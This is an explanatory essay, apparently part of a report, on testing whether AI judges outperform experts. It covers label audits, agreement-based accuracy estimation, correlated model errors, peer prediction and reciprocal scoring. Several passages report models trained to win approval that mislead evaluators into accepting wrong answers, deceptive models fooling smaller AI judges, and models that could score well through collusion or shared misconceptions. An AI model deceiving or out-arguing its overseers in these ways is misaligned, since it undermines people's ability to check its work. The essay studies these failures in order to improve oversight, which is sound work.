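None of this tests the AI's verdicts. RapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI's advice improved the papers. Turner accepts the result for feedback but thinks an accountable person should still decide what to publish. The complaints about the AI reviews at AAAI-26 suggest that finding faults and judging a paper's importance are separate skills.

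Even for feedback, the result depends on what the judges compare. In a study behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. On a measure combining correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. On whole reviews, the GPT-5.2 reviewer matched or beat that human on only 48.6% of papers. The top-rated reviewer is a demanding standard, since picking the best of several noisy ratings favours the humans. Still, the AI had a clear lead on individual criticisms but not on whole reviews, and its lead on criticisms is even weaker evidence of how well it would judge a paper overall.

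A tester could use the rapidPeer manuscripts to check verdicts. The oldest are from 2019, so many of the manuscripts have probably appeared in journals by now. New experts and a model could read the original drafts and predict which papers other researchers later confirmed or built on. The tester would have to check that the model did not remember the published versions.

### Evidence that could favour the model over the experts

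To show that a model exceeds experts, a tester needs cases where the two disagree and something other than expert opinion settles who was right. Later outcomes are the most direct evidence. When a model and an expert choose differently between two options, the outcome can show which of them was right. If the model is right in 60% of these disagreements, the tester needs about 200 of them to distinguish it from a model that guesses. If the model and the expert agree on 63% of pairs of options, it takes about 540 pairs to get 200 disagreements.

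The outcome used to judge an AI must also allow an unpopular choice to score well. Artiles and colleagues trained their system on papers from before 2025 and tested whether it could pick out combinations of ideas that first appeared in 2025 papers. Its selections contained 35.9 times as many of these combinations as random selections would have. For strictly novel combinations, the best result was 3.24 times as many. Both results are better than chance, but the test measures whether researchers went on to publish a combination, so an excellent idea that everyone ignored would count as a failure.

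Experts can also provide evidence by changing their minds. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues asked specialists to answer GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in their own fields. They got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. A tester could likewise show experts a model's explanations and count the times they change their minds, but only when they give a reason that others can check without trusting the model. The reason might be an overlooked paper, a bug or an invalid step in a proof.

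Some disagreements about open safety questions would qualify, such as those in TASTE where one researcher had misread a proposal or did not know of earlier work. A model that noticed such a mistake could prove its point immediately, but explaining its view would not be enough to settle a difference in empirical expectations.

Testers can look for the same kind of evidence across a whole test with a label audit. They collect the items on which the model confidently disagrees with the label, then ask people to re-examine them with more time or information. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller did something similar with ten widely used machine-learning test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels based on models' predictions, and human reviewers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least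 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong.

Wrong labels can reverse a comparison between a model and an expert. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels on two-way choices are wrong. A model answers 80% of the items correctly, both where the label is right and where it is wrong. An expert shares the misconceptions behind the wrong labels and gets all 100 of those items wrong, but answers 75% of the other 900 correctly. The model is then right on 80% of all items and the expert on 67.5%, but when they are scored against the labels, the model gets 74% and the expert 77.5%.

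| | Agreement with the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 74% | 80% |
| Expert | 77.5% | 67.5% |

The model disagrees with 260 labels, and a perfect audit of those would find that 80 are wrong. It would miss the 20 wrong labels that the model agrees with, so the model's corrected score would be 82%, which is slightly too high. The tester can avoid this by also auditing a random sample of the items on which the model and the label agree. The auditors should not know whether the model agreed with the label on any given item. They should also be people, or at least a very different model, because an AI auditor may share the first model's errors.

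In both discussions and audits, people can mistake a persuasive answer for a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval on difficult reading and programming questions. Evaluators had three to ten minutes per question. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it made evaluators more likely to accept the models' wrong answers. An expert who gives in to a model may therefore have learned something or may simply have been out-argued.

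A tester can separate the effect of persuasion from the merit of the model's answer by sometimes telling the model to argue for the answer it rejected. Suppose experts switch to the model's side 40% of the time when it argues for its own answer, and 30% of the time when it argues for the one it rejected. Most of the switching would then be due to persuasion, and only the extra 10 percentage points would suggest that the model's own answer had merit. The tester could also give a second group of experts the paper or line of code that the model pointed to, without the model's argument or conclusion. If they reached the same verdict as the experts who switched, the evidence probably changed those experts' minds.

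## Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Outcomes and audits only help with questions whose answers eventually become known. Other methods estimate each judge's accuracy only from how often the judges agree. If these methods worked on open safety questions, a tester could show that a model was more accurate than experts without learning any of the right answers. They work when judges make mistakes independently, but AI models often make the same mistakes.

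### From agreement to accuracy

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene estimated how reliably anaesthetists judged patients' fitness for an anaesthetic, without knowing the patients' true condition. A year later Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved a similar problem for two tuberculosis tests when doctors couldn't assume that either test was always correct. Both methods rest on the idea that judges who make errors independently will agree often only if they are usually right.

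The simplest case has three judges and yes-or-no questions. Suppose half of the right answers are yes, each judge is as accurate on yes as on no, and one judge's mistakes have no bearing on another's. Two judges then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

where a1 and a2 are their accuracies. The equation becomes simpler if 0 stands for chance and 1 for perfection. Let c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair, and e = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each judge. Then

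c12 = e1 × e2

Three judges give three such equations. Multiplying c12 by c13 gives e1² × e2 × e3, and dividing by c23 removes the other two judges:

e1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23)

If every pair agrees on 68% of questions, each c is 0.36 and each e is 0.6, so each judge is 80% accurate. The formula can also rank judges. If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, the judges are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

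Cultural consensus theory uses the same equation, but only to measure how closely someone follows the group's standard. To treat the result as accuracy, a tester has to assume that the judges' shared standard is correct. The votes can't confirm this, since with three judges who are each right only 20% of the time, each pair would also agree on 68% of questions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies Dawid and Skene's model to AI judges, uses the majority vote to choose between the high and low accuracy estimates. That choice is wrong whenever most of the judges share a misconception.

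Dawid and Skene's full method also handles judges who favour one answer and questions with more than two answers. For yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Use the provisional answers to estimate how often each judge is right when the answer is yes and when it is no.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable.
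4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

Hui and Walter needed only two tests because they compared two groups of people with different rates of disease. They could measure three numbers in each group: the shares who tested positive on both tests, on the first only and on the second only. These six numbers are enough to find the six unknowns, which are the disease rate in each group and each test's accuracy on sick and on healthy people. A tester could likewise use one expert, one model and two pools of proposals. But the method assumes that each judge is equally accurate in both pools, and bad proposals are probably harder to spot in the stronger pool.

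### Two explanations for the same votes

The researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed on 68% of their strongly held preferences after discussion. If their errors were independent, the formula implies that each would be right 80% of the time. Without that assumption, we know only that they are wrong at least 16% of the time on average, because one of the two must be wrong in the 32% of cases where they disagree. They could be wrong far more often if they usually make the same errors.

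Shared errors can also make the wrong judge look better. Suppose two models agree with each other on 90% of questions, and each agrees with an expert on 68%. The formula gives

- each model: √(0.8 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.89, or 95% accuracy
- the expert: √(0.36 × 0.36 / 0.8) = 0.40, or 70% accuracy

Yet the two models and the expert may all be 80% accurate. If the models erred independently, they would both be wrong on 4% of questions. If they are instead wrong together on 15%, they will agree with each other on 90%, and each can still agree with the expert on 68%.

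Adding a second expert exposes the problem but doesn't solve it. Say this expert agrees with each of the other three judges on 68% of questions. The formula now gives a model 95% accuracy when the tester applies it to two models and one expert, but 80% when the tester applies it to one model and two experts. Some of the judges must share errors, but there are at least two explanations:

| | Models share errors | Experts share errors |
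|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy of each expert | 80% | 70% |
| Agreement between the models | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between the experts | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement between a model and an expert | 68% | 68% |

The two explanations can produce the same pattern of votes, so more votes from these judges would not distinguish them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) replaces the usual assumption that judges err independently with a model of how AI judges' errors are related. Such a method can detect that some judges share errors, but here it would need a further assumption to identify which ones.

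On questions where the two models agree and an expert disagrees, the models are right 56% of the time under the first explanation and 99% under the second. Ten such questions with known answers would nearly always show which explanation is correct. A tester could find them among checkable questions, but would then have to assume that the judges share errors to the same extent on open questions.

### How often models make the same mistakes

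*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

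Overlap of this kind distorts the scores that AI judges give. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark the answers of others and found that the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias, using a measure of agreement between two models that subtracts the amount expected from their accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

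Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel of AI judges really provides. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

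effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 / 0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since pairs from the same company were only slightly more alike than pairs from different companies. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority, although it did slightly better than the majority on another dataset.

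Some of these errors may be defensible readings that most people did not share. But Kohli also found about 2.0 effective votes on a different test with fixed answers. For people, Kohli estimated between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by drawing ten answers at random from the crowd's responses to each item, so the estimate would not reflect any errors that particular people tend to share.

Wrong answer keys can also make models appear to share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

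Newer results suggest that the value of agreement depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was the best way to pick out correct answers without an answer key on all seven of its benchmarks. Agreement was especially reliable in competition mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers and models rarely give the same one.

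When judges choose between two research proposals, there is only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. Testers could make agreement better evidence of accuracy by asking for a more specific answer, such as the main flaw in a proposal, though judges with the same misconception might still name the same flaw.

### Errors learned from human judges

Comparing a model with human experts is safer when their mistakes are unrelated. Training on human approval makes this less likely, because it leaves in place the mistakes that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents trained with the same reward model inherit its systematic errors. Two models trained this way may therefore share mistakes with each other and with the experts.

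In that case, even consistent results can be wrong. Suppose two models and an expert are each only 70% accurate, but every pair agrees on 90% of questions because they learned the same misconceptions. The formula would estimate that all three are 95% accurate, and independent judges with that accuracy could produce the same votes. The tester would see no conflict between the expert and the models to suggest a problem.

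A misleading piece of work can also cause several judges to err together. If the same paper fools three judges, their agreement will count as evidence that all three are accurate. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested whether small AI judges gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores were a worse guide to honesty than random guesses. These judges were far smaller than today's leading models, but Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports that misleading work is also a problem for AI tools that might otherwise relieve the crisis in peer review.

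### Peer prediction

The methods so far also assume that judges report what they think. Economists have designed payments that encourage honesty even when nobody can check the answers. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, a judge earns more when their answer helps predict another judge's.

Suppose half of all proposals are good, and two reviewers are each 80% accurate with independent errors. When one reviewer thinks a proposal is good, the chance that the other will agree rises from 50% to 68%. One version of the method pays ln(0.68 / 0.5) = 0.31 if their answers match and ln(0.32 / 0.5) = −0.45 if they don't. An honest reviewer can expect

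0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45 = 0.07

while someone who answers at random can expect −0.07. Honest work therefore pays, provided the other reviewer is honest too.

But reviewers could score higher by agreeing on something easier to judge. If they all called the longer half of the proposals good, each would know the others' answers. Once the scoring adjusted to this pattern, each would score ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69, about ten times as much as for honest work. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown described this weakness in 2016 and suggested having a trusted evaluator check some of the answers. It is unclear who that evaluator would be for open safety questions.

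Srinivasan and Morgenstern designed a version for academic conferences. A reviewer predicts a colleague's score, sees a third reviewer's score and predicts again. If seeing that score improved the prediction, the third reviewer earns credits, which they can spend on getting their own papers reviewed. Srinivasan and Morgenstern proved that reviewers earn the most credits through honest effort when everyone else is honest, but they did not try the design at a conference.

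Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subjects. A model about sixty times smaller scored each answer by how well it helped predict the others. Training on these scores restored most of the accuracy a model had lost after being taught to deceive. The scores also distinguished honest from deceptive models more than 100 times the scorer's size, where ordinary AI judges had failed.

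This is encouraging for catching a lone deceiver, but less so for catching shared errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that participants do best by being honest if they start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, or if there are enough participants with varied beliefs. They leave collusion as an open problem. Models that shared a misconception could predict one another very well and so earn high scores without colluding. The experiment also scored answers to questions with known solutions, not judgments of research.

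### Answers that are more popular than expected

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn rewards for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The method assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who holds a view will then expect others to underestimate how common it is, so answering honestly gives them the best chance of a reward.

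In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. Psychologists who were given the method's incentive to answer truthfully admitted to more of these practices. This suggests the method can make scientists more candid, though their candid answers can still be wrong.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison of actual and predicted votes to choose the right answer. Suppose a group of researchers votes on whether a monitoring method works. They know that 90% would say yes if it did, and that 60% would say yes if it didn't, because few have heard about a failed replication. Without knowing which is true, they predict on average that 75% will say yes, but only 60% do. "No" gets 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 25%,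 so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer and the method chooses it, even though most people said yes.

Prelec and colleagues tested this rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals, where many people wrongly choose the most famous city. The rule depends on a minority that knows something and also knows that most others don't. There may be no such minority for questions about future AI systems, and Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can find only the answer that best fits the evidence people have.

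In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to AI models and showed that, under their assumptions, it is no better than a majority vote. They think capable models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. They also proposed an inverse version, which beat majority voting on several benchmarks. Their main analysis assumes that models err independently, but the measurements of shared errors suggest otherwise. They also calculated the expected votes from past patterns of agreement instead of asking the models to predict them, so models might still be able to recognise when most other models will be wrong.

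### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simpler method for scoring forecasts that nobody can check. The method divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to look for the truth.

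In a randomised experiment on questions that did have answers, people with this incentive forecast as accurately as people whose rewards depended on the outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. Karger and colleagues then asked two groups of very accurate forecasters to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The two groups ranked the policies similarly. Karger and colleagues consider the rankings sound in hindsight, although nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policies.

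The method discourages people from using knowledge that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other side will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when the information is an obscure article, but not when it is an original insight, so an AI judge that had an insight the experts lacked would score higher by hiding it.

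Forecasters have already used the method on long-run AI risk. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommended it for questions that will be answered too late to score. That year Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran a tournament in which 169 participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of other groups. After months of discussion, the median AI expert still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Members of either group could score well by accurately predicting the other group's forecasts, even if they thought those forecasts were wrong, so the scores would not show which group was closer to the truth.
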